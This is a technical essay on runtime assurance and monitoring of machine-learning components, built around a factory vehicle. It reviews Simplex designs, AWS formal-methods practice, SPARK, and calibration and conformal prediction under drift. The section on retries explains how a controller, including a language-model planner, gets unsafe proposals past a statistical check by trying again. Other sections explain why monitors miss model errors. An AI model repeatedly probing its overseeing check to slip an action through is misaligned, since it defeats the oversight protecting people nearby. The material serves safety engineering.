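On the factory vehicle, the switch could ignore pallets outside the aisle by using a learned component that reads floor markings, but it couldn't use the person detector's output to decide that an object is harmless.

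The guarantee covers cases in which only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails as well, using it in the safety layer adds risk. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone leads to a dangerous driving decision, *f*₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of a dangerous decision when both components fail is then:

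| Design | Formula | If each *f* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 75% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 62.5% |

Bansal and colleagues argue that this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because neither design promises safety when lane detection fails. That is correct, but a manufacturer still has to account for the added risk. Independence is also harder to establish in practice than on a diagram. In the experiments, a single network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data, so glare on the camera might corrupt both at once.

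The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned system miss a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected system crashed in all ten runs, while the two designs with a safety layer, Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex, always stopped in time. With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven, again without collisions. The completed runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected system.

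Before braking, the safety layer can also report the violated constraint to the main controller and request a new plan, which it checks like any other. With this method, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs in a different simulator. All of these tests assumed working sensors and obstacles that don't move towards the car, so the results don't yet apply to a factory where people walk about.

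### When the main controller can try again

Asking for a new plan is safe if the check never makes a mistake. But many checks are statistical, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how retries undermine them. This theoretical preprint from September covers any main controller that makes proposals, such as a trained network or a language-model planner.

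Suppose the vehicle's planner proposes ways around a blocked aisle, all of them unsafe, and a check wrongly admits each unsafe proposal with a probability of 5%. The planner keeps trying until one passes. If the errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe proposal gets through in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 0.40 for 10 tries and 0.92 for 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious, since it is enough that its proposals differ. The result depends on how the errors are related:

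| Tries | All errors occur together | Independent errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

One remedy is to measure the error rate after all the retries, as Cho and Sun did for answers about financial reports, but the result applies only to the model they tested. Wan and colleagues want a guarantee that holds however the main controller changes. They show that the switch must certify a whole set of allowed actions at once, and that the relevant error is the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. No smaller number can serve as a guarantee, because the worst possible main controller would choose the unsafe action.

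The switch can construct the set of allowed actions by finding every state consistent with the sensor data and keeping only the actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the scanner measures 3 metres to a pallet and may be wrong by half a metre either way. A speed of 2 metres per second is safe if the true distance is 3.5 metres but unsafe if it is 2.5. The switch therefore allows only speeds that are safe at 2.5 metres, which in this case means up to 1.79 metres per second. It will reject a request for 2 metres per second no matter how many times the planner repeats it.

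For a whole period of operation, the probability of a safety violation is then at most

Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range consistent with the sensor readings. *ε*ₜ is the probability that the switch, at step *t*, allows an action that is unsafe in at least one state in that range. *η* is the risk left over from the design, such as the risk that the proof of the fallback relies on a wrong assumption about the brakes.

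A switch that makes a fixed comparison between numbers has an *ε*ₜ of zero. At ten decisions per second, an eight-hour shift has 288,000 decisions. If *ε*ₜ were one in a million, it would add up to 29% over the shift. With *ε*ₜ at zero, Γ at 1 in 10,000 and *η* at 1 in 100,000, the bound for the whole shift is 0.011%. The original Simplex design is the special case with perfect knowledge of the state and one proposal at a time, where only *η* remains in the bound.

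The bound depends on conditions that are easy to violate:

- The main controller must have no other route to the motors.
- Γ has to cover all measurements together and the whole period. If a system estimates 13 quantities separately at 95% confidence, with independent errors, all 13 ranges are correct only 51% of the time.
- The sensor ranges must hold for any main controller. Conformal prediction calibrated on one version of the driving software doesn't ensure this, because a new version may take the vehicle into situations where the errors are larger.
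- The switch can't waive its check because the main controller reports high confidence. A faulty controller might always report high confidence. An uncertainty estimate from the detector may therefore restrict the allowed actions further, but it must never extend them.

Wan and colleagues prove these results but report no experiments. They assume the fallback has already been proved, and they consider only one switch. A vehicle with separate switches for steering and braking would need a new analysis.

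### Reliability and usefulness when the state is partly hidden

No switch can compensate for sensors that don't show what it needs to know. At a corner between two racks, the vehicle's scanner gives the same readings whether or not a worker is standing behind the rack. Driving on at full speed is safe in one case and dangerous in the other. For any such pair of situations, Wan and colleagues prove that

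*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

Here *α* is the highest acceptable probability of allowing an unsafe action when the worker is there, and *β* is the probability of refusing full speed when the corner is clear. *δ* measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

With the scanner alone, *δ* is 0. If the manufacturer accepts an *α* of 1%, the switch must refuse full speed at least 99% of the time when nobody is there. A ceiling sensor that raises *δ* to 0.9 would reduce this minimum to 9%. Better software on the vehicle can't reduce it because the readings don't contain the necessary information.

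The manufacturer has options besides a better sensor. A barrier could keep people away from the corner, or the vehicle could pass the corner at a speed that is safe in either case. If there is no such speed, the fallback has to take over.

### Systems without a safe stop

Runtime assurance can work for systems that can't safely stop, such as an aircraft in flight or a pendulum that falls over as soon as its controller pauses. The conditions for safety require a fallback that can keep the system in recoverable states, as the climb does in Auto GCAS and the classical controller does for the pendulum.

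Such a fallback is harder to verify than a brake. Even the factory vehicle would need one if its route crossed a lane for forklift trucks, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Suppose the vehicle is 1.5 metres long and the lane is 4 metres wide. It can still stop short of the lane until it is 3 metres away. From there it has to travel 8.5 metres to clear the lane, which takes 4.25 seconds at full speed. The fallback must be able to steer the vehicle across, and the switch must check beforehand that the way will stay clear. A forklift at 3 metres per second covers almost 13 metres in that time, so the sensors must cover at least that distance on both sides. The specialist would have to include all of this in the proof, and a barrier that stops the forklifts might cost less.

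An unreliable fallback also limits the guarantee for the whole system. The bound by Wan and colleagues must hold even when the main controller is so bad that the fallback is constantly in use. Any weakness in the fallback therefore increases *η*, however good the sensors and the switch are.

Some systems have no usable fallback. Closing the feed valve doesn't make a chemical reactor safe if the reaction keeps producing heat and the cooling depends on the controller that has failed. The operator would first have to install independent cooling, much as Darlington's shutdown systems are separate from the ones that run the plant. Without it, the safety evidence has to cover the main controller itself.

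## Using light methods widely and proof at a few boundaries

If a system has no usable fallback, its safety evidence has to cover the main software, which is usually too large to prove correct. Some engineers would therefore apply lighter checks to all of the software, run them automatically with every change, and use proof only where a fault would do the most harm. The lightest checks are static analysis and ordinary tests, followed by random tests against a specification and model checks of the design.

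Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has worked this way for over a decade and has published several accounts of it.

### From TLA+ to P

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes how AWS engineers adopted TLA+, a language that specifies a design in the notation of logic and set theory. If the factory vehicle's braking controller may resume only from a standstill, the rule in TLA+ could be

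state = "parked" ∧ ¬stop ∧ state′ = "driving"

The prime marks the value after the step, so the controller may go from parked to driving only while no stop command is active.

An engineer on the database service DynamoDB learned TLA+ and specified the service's replication and fault tolerance in a couple of weeks. A model checker then found a bug that could lose customers' data and that design reviews, code reviews and extensive tests had missed. The shortest sequence of events leading to the bug had 35 steps. By 2015, engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems.

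The 2015 article reports that engineers at every level of seniority got useful results from TLA+ within two to three weeks. However, Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers struggled to become productive when AWS extended the method beyond the first teams, apparently because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than a programming language. Both accounts can be right if the early users were unusually motivated. Several had taught themselves TLA+, some on evenings and weekends.

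AWS has been developing a language called P since 2019, partly to solve this problem. In P, engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. This suits AWS's programmers, who mostly build systems out of small services that communicate this way. The detector, fleet server and braking controller in the vehicle example would each be a state machine. The rule above would become an instruction for the controller's parked state: when a resume message arrives, start driving unless a stop command is active.

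AWS used P when changing S3, a storage service that was already running. S3 originally offered only eventual consistency, so a program could read an object just after an update and still get the old version. To guarantee that programs would get the new version, engineers had to make several difficult changes to the index that locates objects. They modelled the new design in P, which exposed several errors early in development.

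### One specification for designs, tests and logs

A correct design doesn't guarantee correct code. Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how they could know the code implemented the verified design, and the 2015 article's answer is "we do not know".

In 2023, the P team built PObserve to narrow this gap. It reads structured logs from a test or from the live service and checks whether the P specification allows the recorded behaviour. Suppose the vehicle's log shows a stop command, then a resume message, then movement, with no record that the stop command had ended. PObserve would report a violation. This could happen even if the design had passed every model check, since the programmer could have implemented the rule wrongly. Unlike a model check, PObserve covers only what happened in the recorded runs.

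A specification can also serve as a test oracle, which supplies the correct result for each test. AWS uses specifications this way in fault injection, where engineers deliberately cause errors and delays. Amazon's online shop ran 733 fault-injection experiments to prepare for its 2024 Prime Day sale. Brooker and Desai cite a study of distributed systems in which 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors. They report that checking a system's behaviour against a formal specification catches many more bugs than looking for errors in metrics and logs.

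The models can also be used to simulate overload, where repeated requests may keep a service from recovering even though no part of it has a logical error. AWS can thus get several uses from the work of writing a specification. The vehicle's manufacturer could do the same on a smaller scale. It could check a design change against the rule that the vehicle never drives while a stop command is active, then check test runs and each night's logs against the same rule.

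### Random tests of S3's storage software

ShardStore is the software that stores S3's data on individual disks. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, considered a full proof impractical because ShardStore had over 40,000 lines of code that changed frequently. They relied mainly on property-based testing, which generates random inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each:

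1. Engineers write a reference model, which is a much simpler program with the same interface. ShardStore's index is a complicated structure on disk, but its reference model is an ordinary lookup table in memory.
2. The test generates a random sequence of operations, such as writing, reading and rebooting.
3. It runs each operation on both programs and compares the results.
4. If the results differ, the test removes operations from the sequence for as long as the failure still occurs. In one case, this reduced 61 operations with nine crashes to six operations with one crash.

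The team runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. For tests with crashes, the reference model also specifies which recent data the software may lose. Separate tools test tasks that run at the same time by varying the order of their steps. One tries every order for small pieces of code, and another samples orders at random for larger ones.

The reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of ShardStore. Adding the test code brings this to about 20%.

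These checks kept 16 issues out of production. One could have made stored data inaccessible, but only if a crash lost part of a record and a random identifier ended in the same bytes that mark the start of a record. Two of the 16 appear to have been errors in the reference models, so the team had to check its specification as well as its code.

Two experts in formal methods worked full-time on the models and tests for nine months, and a third for three months, a total of 21 person-months. ShardStore's engineers, who had no experience with formal methods, then took over most of the work. When *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* appeared, engineers outside the expert group were the last to have edited 18% of the lines in the test code. Later slides with the same title report that a third of the engineers had written new models or checks.

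Writing the models in Rust, the language of ShardStore, helped with this handover. The experts had first used special modelling languages, but switched when they discussed maintenance with the team. Unit tests also use the models as stand-ins for real components, so an engineer who adds a feature often has to update the model to make the tests work.

The tests missed at least one bug. An engineer had added a cache, which keeps recently used data in memory, and every test made it very large. The tests therefore rarely ran the code for data that wasn't in the cache, and a later change introduced the bug there. A reviewer found it by reading the code, and the tests also found it once the team had made the cache smaller.

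ShardStore is an imperfect precedent for the vehicle. The experts started early in its development, so they didn't have to retrofit anything. S3 also keeps copies of data on several machines, so a fault in one doesn't lose a customer's data, whereas the vehicle has only one set of brakes. But the braking controller is far smaller than ShardStore, and its reference model might need only a few lines to track whether a stop command is active.

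### Proof for Cedar and Firecracker

Brooker and Desai consider proof worth its cost at critical security boundaries. One such boundary is authorisation, the decision about who may do what.

Cedar is a language in which developers write access rules for their applications. Its engine receives a request, for example to read a file, and allows or denies it. Let *P* be the set of "permit" rules that apply to the request and *F* the set of "forbid" rules that apply. The engine should follow

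allow ⇔ *P* ≠ ∅ and *F* = ∅

Cedar's engine allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team modelled the engine in Lean, a programming language with a theorem prover, and proved this property and others. The most demanding proof concerned the validator, which checks rules for errors before anyone uses them. The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust code.

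The proofs apply to the model, so the team uses differential testing to compare the model with the production code. A generator sends the same random rules, data and requests to both, and any disagreement reveals a bug. The generator first creates a description of the possible data, then creates rules and requests that fit it, because most rules would refer to users or files that don't exist if these inputs were chosen independently.

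Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs, including one that could have kept the validator running forever. Random tests found 21 more. Eight of these came from tests of the code that reads and formats rules, which the team hadn't modelled in Lean.

The team had considered two ways to close the gap between model and product. It could have generated the production code from Lean, but few programmers know Lean, and faults in generated code are hard to trace. It could also have verified the Rust code directly, but the tools available in 2024 couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library.

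These tools change quickly. Brooker and Desai describe a Cedar model written in Dafny, another language for verified programs, although Disselkoen and colleagues had already described the one in Lean. Pant (2026) writes in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that AWS now runs about 100 million differential tests of Cedar every night.

Another AWS project is closer to the situation of a company with an old product. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* reports that AWS engineers wrote an authorisation engine in Dafny and translated it into readable Java. Before deployment, they compared their specification with the existing system on 10¹⁵ production samples to make sure the two matched. Few manufacturers have that much data, but the vehicle's manufacturer could compare a new braking controller with three years of recorded stops, provided the logs are complete.

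AWS also uses proof for Firecracker, which runs customers' programs in small virtual machines. A customer's program uses emulated devices, such as a disk, through memory that it shares with the host computer. The program can write anything into that memory, so Firecracker must handle every possible value safely.

Its engineers check this with Kani, a model checker that works directly on Rust code. They write a harness, which resembles a unit test except that one input can stand for every possible value. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) report in *Kani* that Firecracker has 34 harnesses, which run on every code change and take 21 minutes. One harness exposed a bug that let a customer's machine crash Firecracker at start-up by placing a data structure at a reserved address. Another exposed a rounding error that let customers exceed their data limit by up to 0.01%.

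Kani normally handles a loop by copying its body a fixed number of times. One loop in Firecracker calculates the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers and repeats at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 covers every case. The resulting formula was so large that the check didn't finish within an hour. With a loop invariant, the check took about half a second, but it proved only that the result is greater than zero. The solver couldn't automatically prove that the result divides both numbers. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has to read both the property it establishes and the harness's assumptions. If the assumptions contradict each other, no input satisfies them and every property passes.

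### SPARK's five levels

AWS put its ladder together from separate tools, while SPARK offers one within a single language. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada with its own verification tools. Dross, Foliard and colleagues, in *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, define five levels of assurance, each of which includes the guarantees of the levels below it. The right-hand column applies them to the vehicle's braking controller:

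| Level | Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code follows SPARK's strict language rules | No function has hidden side effects |
| Bronze | Variables have values before use, and data flows correctly | The controller never uses a speed variable before it has a value |
| Silver | No run-time errors | The force calculation never divides by zero |
| Gold | Chosen key properties hold | The vehicle never drives while a stop command is active |
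| Platinum | The code meets a complete specification | Every output is correct for every input and state |

The engineering company Altran UK uses Silver as its default for all integrity levels. At levels 1 and 2, it considers Gold for properties that are easy to prove but hard to test, and it rarely attempts Platinum below level 3. Bronze can be enough for software below level 1 if other evidence rules out run-time errors. One product can also combine proof levels. In the SHOLIS system, the parts at integrity level 4 reached Platinum and those at level 2 reached Silver. The tools checked that each part used only the shared data it was allowed to.

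### The trials at Thales

The defence and electronics company Thales had no established practice of formal verification when it tried SPARK in 2016 and 2017. Its engineers worked on air-defence software in the first study and on cryptography in the second:

| Software | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mature application, about 300,000 lines | 5 person-days planned | Not all of the code reached Stone in that time |
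| One function of under 10 lines | Under an hour to set up tests, roughly ten times as long for contracts | The contracts were as long and complex as the code |
| Code generator, 2,000 lines plus 21,000 generated | Under half a day per few hundred lines up to Silver, then 2 days for Gold | Removed a hidden weakness in software that had been in use for years |
| 7,000 lines from a control project of 70,000 | Under a day to reach Silver, under a day for contracts | The tools proved safety properties automatically |
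| Part of a cryptographic library, ported from C | Part of a six-month internship | Reached Gold and exposed unused inputs and partly initialised data |
| Similar interface on an Ada library | Part of the same internship | The tools proved 90% of the code automatically |

The effort depended heavily on the kind of code. The 7,000 lines in the control project consisted of state machines, which suited the tools well, as did the window manager at Rockwell Collins. The function of under 10 lines took much longer than its size suggests, and Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical calculations in the near future. The vehicle's braking logic resembles the state machines, so Gold may be achievable there, but it could be much harder to achieve for the braking force calculation.

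The short times in the table don't include all the work. One of the studies also used two days of training and 20 days of consulting, far more than the few days its successful trials took. The air-defence software was also already written in Ada. A manufacturer with a controller in C would have to port it first, as Thales did with the cryptographic library, or use a similar tool for C. Employees of AdaCore, which provides SPARK, co-wrote the paper, though it covers the failures as well as the successes.

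### Finding bugs and showing their absence

The main objection to light methods is that they can find bugs but can't show that none are left. If a fault in the braking controller appears in one of every billion random sequences, ten million tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

Amazon's software for the internet protocol QUIC had a fault of this kind. Almost 17 million random tests found nothing wrong with a function that calculates how much data fits into a message. In 20 seconds, Kani found an error near the point where a number needs two bytes instead of one. Kani also found a bug in Cedar that could crash the engine when a search text contained certain characters. Cedar's differential tests had missed it, even though they compared the code with a formally proved model.

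Supporters of light methods reply that these methods produce the specifications that later proofs need. Writing them was one of the main obstacles for Li and colleagues at BAE Systems. In Amazon's QUIC software, the same harness can run as a random test or as a Kani proof with one extra line of code. SPARK's contracts can also run as checks during tests before anyone tries to prove them.

Hifitime, a time library used on a Moon-landing mission, shows how a project can start with simple checks and add stronger ones later. Its author had little or no experience with formal verification and began with 11 Kani harnesses that checked only whether operations could crash. They revealed eight kinds of bug that 78 existing tests had missed. Delmas and colleagues later added contracts that specified correct results, with help from an AI assistant, and found six more bugs. One was a wrong sign in the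 conversion of negative durations. An existing test had required the wrong result because the test's author had copied the expected value from the program's output. A specification that engineers derive from old code can contain the same kind of mistake.

The reply is less convincing for a large system such as ShardStore. Its reference models leave out most hardware failures, and the team had only begun to experiment with proofs about the models. Bornholt and colleagues cite verified storage systems in which the proof overhead was three to ten times the size of the implementation. At that rate, ShardStore would need between 130,000 and 440,000 additional lines. Random tests may remain the strongest practical form of assurance for a system of this size.

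The vehicle's braking controller is small enough that the manufacturer could also attempt a formal proof. The specialist could spend the first weeks specifying the stop and resume rules, use that specification for random tests and nightly log checks, and then prove that the braking logic follows the same rules. If the year runs out before the proof is complete, the manufacturer will still have tests that its own engineers can maintain.

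## Do estimates and monitors still warn when conditions change?

Nobody can prove the factory vehicle's person detector correct, so the manufacturer has to rely on uncertainty estimates and monitors to learn when the detector is failing. Engineers set these up with past data, but the warnings matter most when conditions no longer match that data, for example in the first dark weeks of winter.

### A 36-month industrial dataset

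*On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) uses data from an industrial test rig at the University of California San Diego. Over 36 months, 16 gas sensors took readings in 13,910 runs, and the models had to identify which of six gases was present. The sensors aged and their surroundings changed, so the data contain real drift, which many studies simulate. The researchers trained their models on half the runs from the first 10 months, checked them on the other half, and tested them on the remaining 26 months. They used algorithms common in manufacturing, including random forests (which average many decision trees), support vector machines (which draw a boundary between classes), and neural networks, both single and in ensembles of ten.

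Accuracy fell strongly for every algorithm. All were well calibrated at first but much less so in the later months. Random forests lost the least calibration, followed by support vector machines and ensembles of neural networks. The forests' confidence also fell noticeably as their accuracy did, so plant operators could treat falling confidence as a sign that the model needs new data. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that each member of an ensemble learns slightly different quirks of the training data, so the members disagree more when the data changes.

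Good calibration in the first 10 months didn't predict good calibration later, so a manufacturer can't pick the most robust method from an acceptance test alone. The study covers a single rig and nobody updated the models, so it tests what happens when a plant leaves a model unattended. The paper lists ordinary causes of drift in factories, such as tool wear, new materials, a changed layout, differently trained operators and recalibrated sensors.

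### Calibration under shift from 2019 to 2026

Two years earlier, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared the main methods under simulated shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted the photographs in two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways at five strengths each. In a third dataset, about clicks on online ads, they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones. The table gives the median expected calibration error over the distorted versions, followed by the 75th percentile, both in percentage points.

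| Data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7 / 28.8 | 4.9 / 18.0 | 3.7 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet | 10.2 / 16.4 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Advertisements | 9.7 / 13.5 | 11.3 / 14.9 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Every method became less reliable as the shift grew. Ensembles did best on the photographs, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. On the advertisements, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, and even the ensemble had no advantage in calibration. In a test on DNA sequences, some from bacteria absent from the classifier's training data, even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence.

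Current vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, seem to be better calibrated to begin with. *M-PFT* (October 2026) tests such a model on four shifted versions of ImageNet that include sketches and artistic renditions. Without further training, the model had an average calibration error of 3.92 percentage points, and the paper's tuning method reduced this to 2.03. These shifts differ from those of 2019, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

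Averages can also hide large differences between datasets. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the calibration error of an untuned model averages 4.43 points over ten datasets but ranges from 1.60 to 9.12 on satellite images. A manufacturer whose images differ from typical internet photographs therefore has to measure calibration on its own data. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models that do well on familiar tests may do much worse under unusual lighting or viewpoints, and that current tests rarely vary the wording of the question.

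### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors are designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, while the operator wants to know when outputs are wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the difference between these two goals in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. One of their networks classified 93.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. As brightness increased, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%, with no obvious point at which the photographs became unfamiliar.

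Suppose a monitor treats photographs at the first level of brightening as unfamiliar and detects them perfectly. Given 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 brightened photographs, it rejects all the brightened ones, although the network gets 804 of them right. It accepts all the ordinary ones, including 63 that the network gets wrong. It therefore catches 196 of the network's 259 errors, and about four out of five of its alarms are unnecessary.

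Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector for two types of network on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the images showed objects the network had never learned to name, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were distorted or when an attacker had altered them.

Even the 7% is probably too favourable for a working plant, because unfamiliar objects are much rarer there than in these tests. If the same network processes 10,000 ordinary photographs and 10,000 of unknown objects, it makes 630 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect detector of unknown objects catches 94% of the errors. With only 100 photographs of unknown objects, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

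The researchers also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the researchers counted the unfamiliar images or the model errors that each monitor caught. A manufacturer should therefore ask a supplier how many of the model's errors a monitor catches. One simple improvement is to set up the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong. For one type of monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms.

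A monitor can catch errors without preventing accidents. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures: the hazard a monitor removes, the hazard that remains, and the loss of availability it causes. They simulated a car with a pedestrian detector in 53 drives with various image faults. In each drive, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car when the contrast was too low or when a detected person appeared implausibly from one image to the next.

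| | Hazard removed | Hazard remaining | Availability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting images with detector errors | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Counting accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

On individual images, the monitor dealt with three quarters of the errors and caused little disruption. Over whole drives, it prevented half the accidents but cut driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the drive. If each image has an independent 6.5% chance of causing a false alarm, about half the drives end within ten images. The researchers chose simple monitors to demonstrate the measures, and only about eight drives would have ended in an accident without the monitor, so a better monitor might do much better. But the example shows that a score per image is a poor guide to how the whole vehicle performs.

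*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) reports a more encouraging result. It found that a drone that uses a monitored camera system to choose its emergency landing site appears much safer than one that opens a parachute wherever it happens to be. Even an imperfect monitor helps in this case, because the alternative is to land without choosing a site at all.

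### Conformal prediction without exchangeability

After a shift, high scores are more common than among the calibration images, so exchangeability fails and the conformal guarantee no longer holds.

Of the detector's 999 calibration images, 49 scored above the threshold of 0.80. Suppose 900 of the images came from bright aisles, including 29 of the high-scoring ones, and 99 came from dim aisles, including the other 20. The sets then miss the right answer for about 3% of bright images and 20% of dim ones, or about 5% overall. If half the images are dim in winter, the overall rate rises to about 12%, although neither the detector nor the threshold has changed.

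Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by giving each calibration image a weight:

*w* = share of such images now / share of such images in the calibration set

Bright images get a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56, and dim ones get 50/10, or 5. The new threshold is the lowest score for which images scoring at or below it make up at least 95% of the total weight. The method also counts the new image as if it had the highest score. If the new image is dim, the total weight is about 1,000, so the images above the threshold can have a combined weight of at most 50. The new image takes up 5 of this, leaving 45, which is enough for only nine dim images. Because 20 dim images scored above the old threshold, the threshold has to rise, and the vehicle will be undecided more often.

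The manufacturer doesn't need new labels for this, since a sample of current images is enough to estimate the share of dim ones. But the guarantee holds only if three conditions are met:

- The weights are right.
- Dim images are as hard to classify as they were during calibration. If the lens is now dirty as well, the old scores are misleading.
- The calibration set contains images of the new kind. If no worker in it wears a new type of reflective suit, there is nothing to give more weight to.

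Large weights also make the threshold less precise. The 999 weighted images give a threshold about as precise as 360 unweighted ones would, by the common rule of thumb (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*².

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the data and learns from its own mistakes. After each decision, it adjusts its working error target:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

Here *α* is the fixed target of 5%, *αₜ* is the working target at step *t*, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a step size *γ* of 0.01, a miss lowers the working target from 5% to 4.05%, which makes the next set more cautious. A set that contains the right answer raises it to 5.05%. Over 10,000 decisions, the method guarantees an average error rate within one percentage point of 5%, however the conditions change.

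The method needs to be given the correct answer after every decision. This works for forecasting a machine's temperature, because the next reading shows whether the forecast was right, but the vehicle gets no such feedback on whether an aisle was clear. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. Six misses in a row push the working target below zero, and every image then counts as undecided for a while, but this correction could come too late for a worker in the aisle.

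### The alarm burden

Dangerous situations are rare, so even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million decisions are hazardous, and a monitor detects 95% of the hazards and raises a false alarm for 1% of the other decisions. It detects 95 hazards and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The vehicle's camera takes a million images in about 28 hours of driving, which would mean a false alarm about every ten seconds.

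| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million decisions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The table uses a fixed hazard detection rate of 95%, but in practice a monitor with a stricter alarm threshold usually misses more hazards.

A change in conditions can greatly increase the burden of alarms. If the factory installs dimmer lamps, a brightness check may raise an alarm for every image, whether or not the detector still works in the new light.

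In the first row, a supervisor who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 99% of the time. Alarm fatigue develops this way, and it is a reasonable response to such a monitor. If supervisors check only one alarm in ten, they will respond to nine or ten of the 100 hazards, although the monitor detects 95. The experiments by Guérin's group don't include people who receive the alarms, so their detection rates are best treated as upper limits for a monitor that only advises.

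An automatic response avoids fatigue, but false alarms then reduce availability, as in the simulated drives, and can even cause harm. In another test in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, a drone's monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured by the unsafe landing sites it rejected, but only about a third when measured by where the drone finally landed. This was partly because the monitor sometimes rejected the only good site.

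### Longer observation, diverse monitors and recalibration

One reply from supporters of monitors is that the vehicle can wait for more than one suspicious image. If it reacts only when two of three successive images raise an alarm, and the monitor's errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.03% and detection rises from 95% to 99%. This delays the reaction by one or two images, in which time a vehicle and a worker approaching each other get 36 to 72 centimetres closer. That is acceptable if the detection range of 4.4 metres has some margin. However, darkness and dirt affect all three images alike, and if the errors always occur together, the delay brings no benefit.

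How long a monitor can take to warn depends on how quickly the danger develops. The gas sensors drifted over months, so a monitor that needs a day of data would still have been useful. It would be too slow to warn of a worker stepping out between two racks.

Another approach is to combine monitors that check different things. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses three for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended approach. The second checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation, detail or number of edges, and the third checks for unusual values inside the network. The first can't detect fog or blur, which don't change the aircraft's position, so there is good reason to add the other two.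 But an image has to pass all three checks, so each additional monitor adds false alarms.

Monitors that share information with a model may fail on the same inputs. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues used photographs with changed lighting to test a monitor that relied on a classifier's internal features. By their figures, about 32% of the classifier's answers were wrong, and about 32% of the monitor's alarms were for wrong answers, so random alarms would have been correct just as often. For a monitor with separately trained features, 38% of alarms were correct. Both monitors were simple designs, but the result suggests that access to a network's internal state does not necessarily reveal its mistakes.

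A different sensor can help more. Suppose the vehicle's laser scanner reports an object within 4.4 metres in every hazardous situation and in 1% of the others. If the monitor's false alarms are unrelated to such objects, requiring both signals reduces the 9,999 false alarms to about 100, and roughly half the remaining alarms are real. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for a convoy of vehicles. It feeds a shift alarm into a probability model along with speed, distance and the quality of the sensor data. The model then chooses among six states, from normal driving to a fallback. The paper tests this only in simulation, and the probabilities in such a model can become outdated too.

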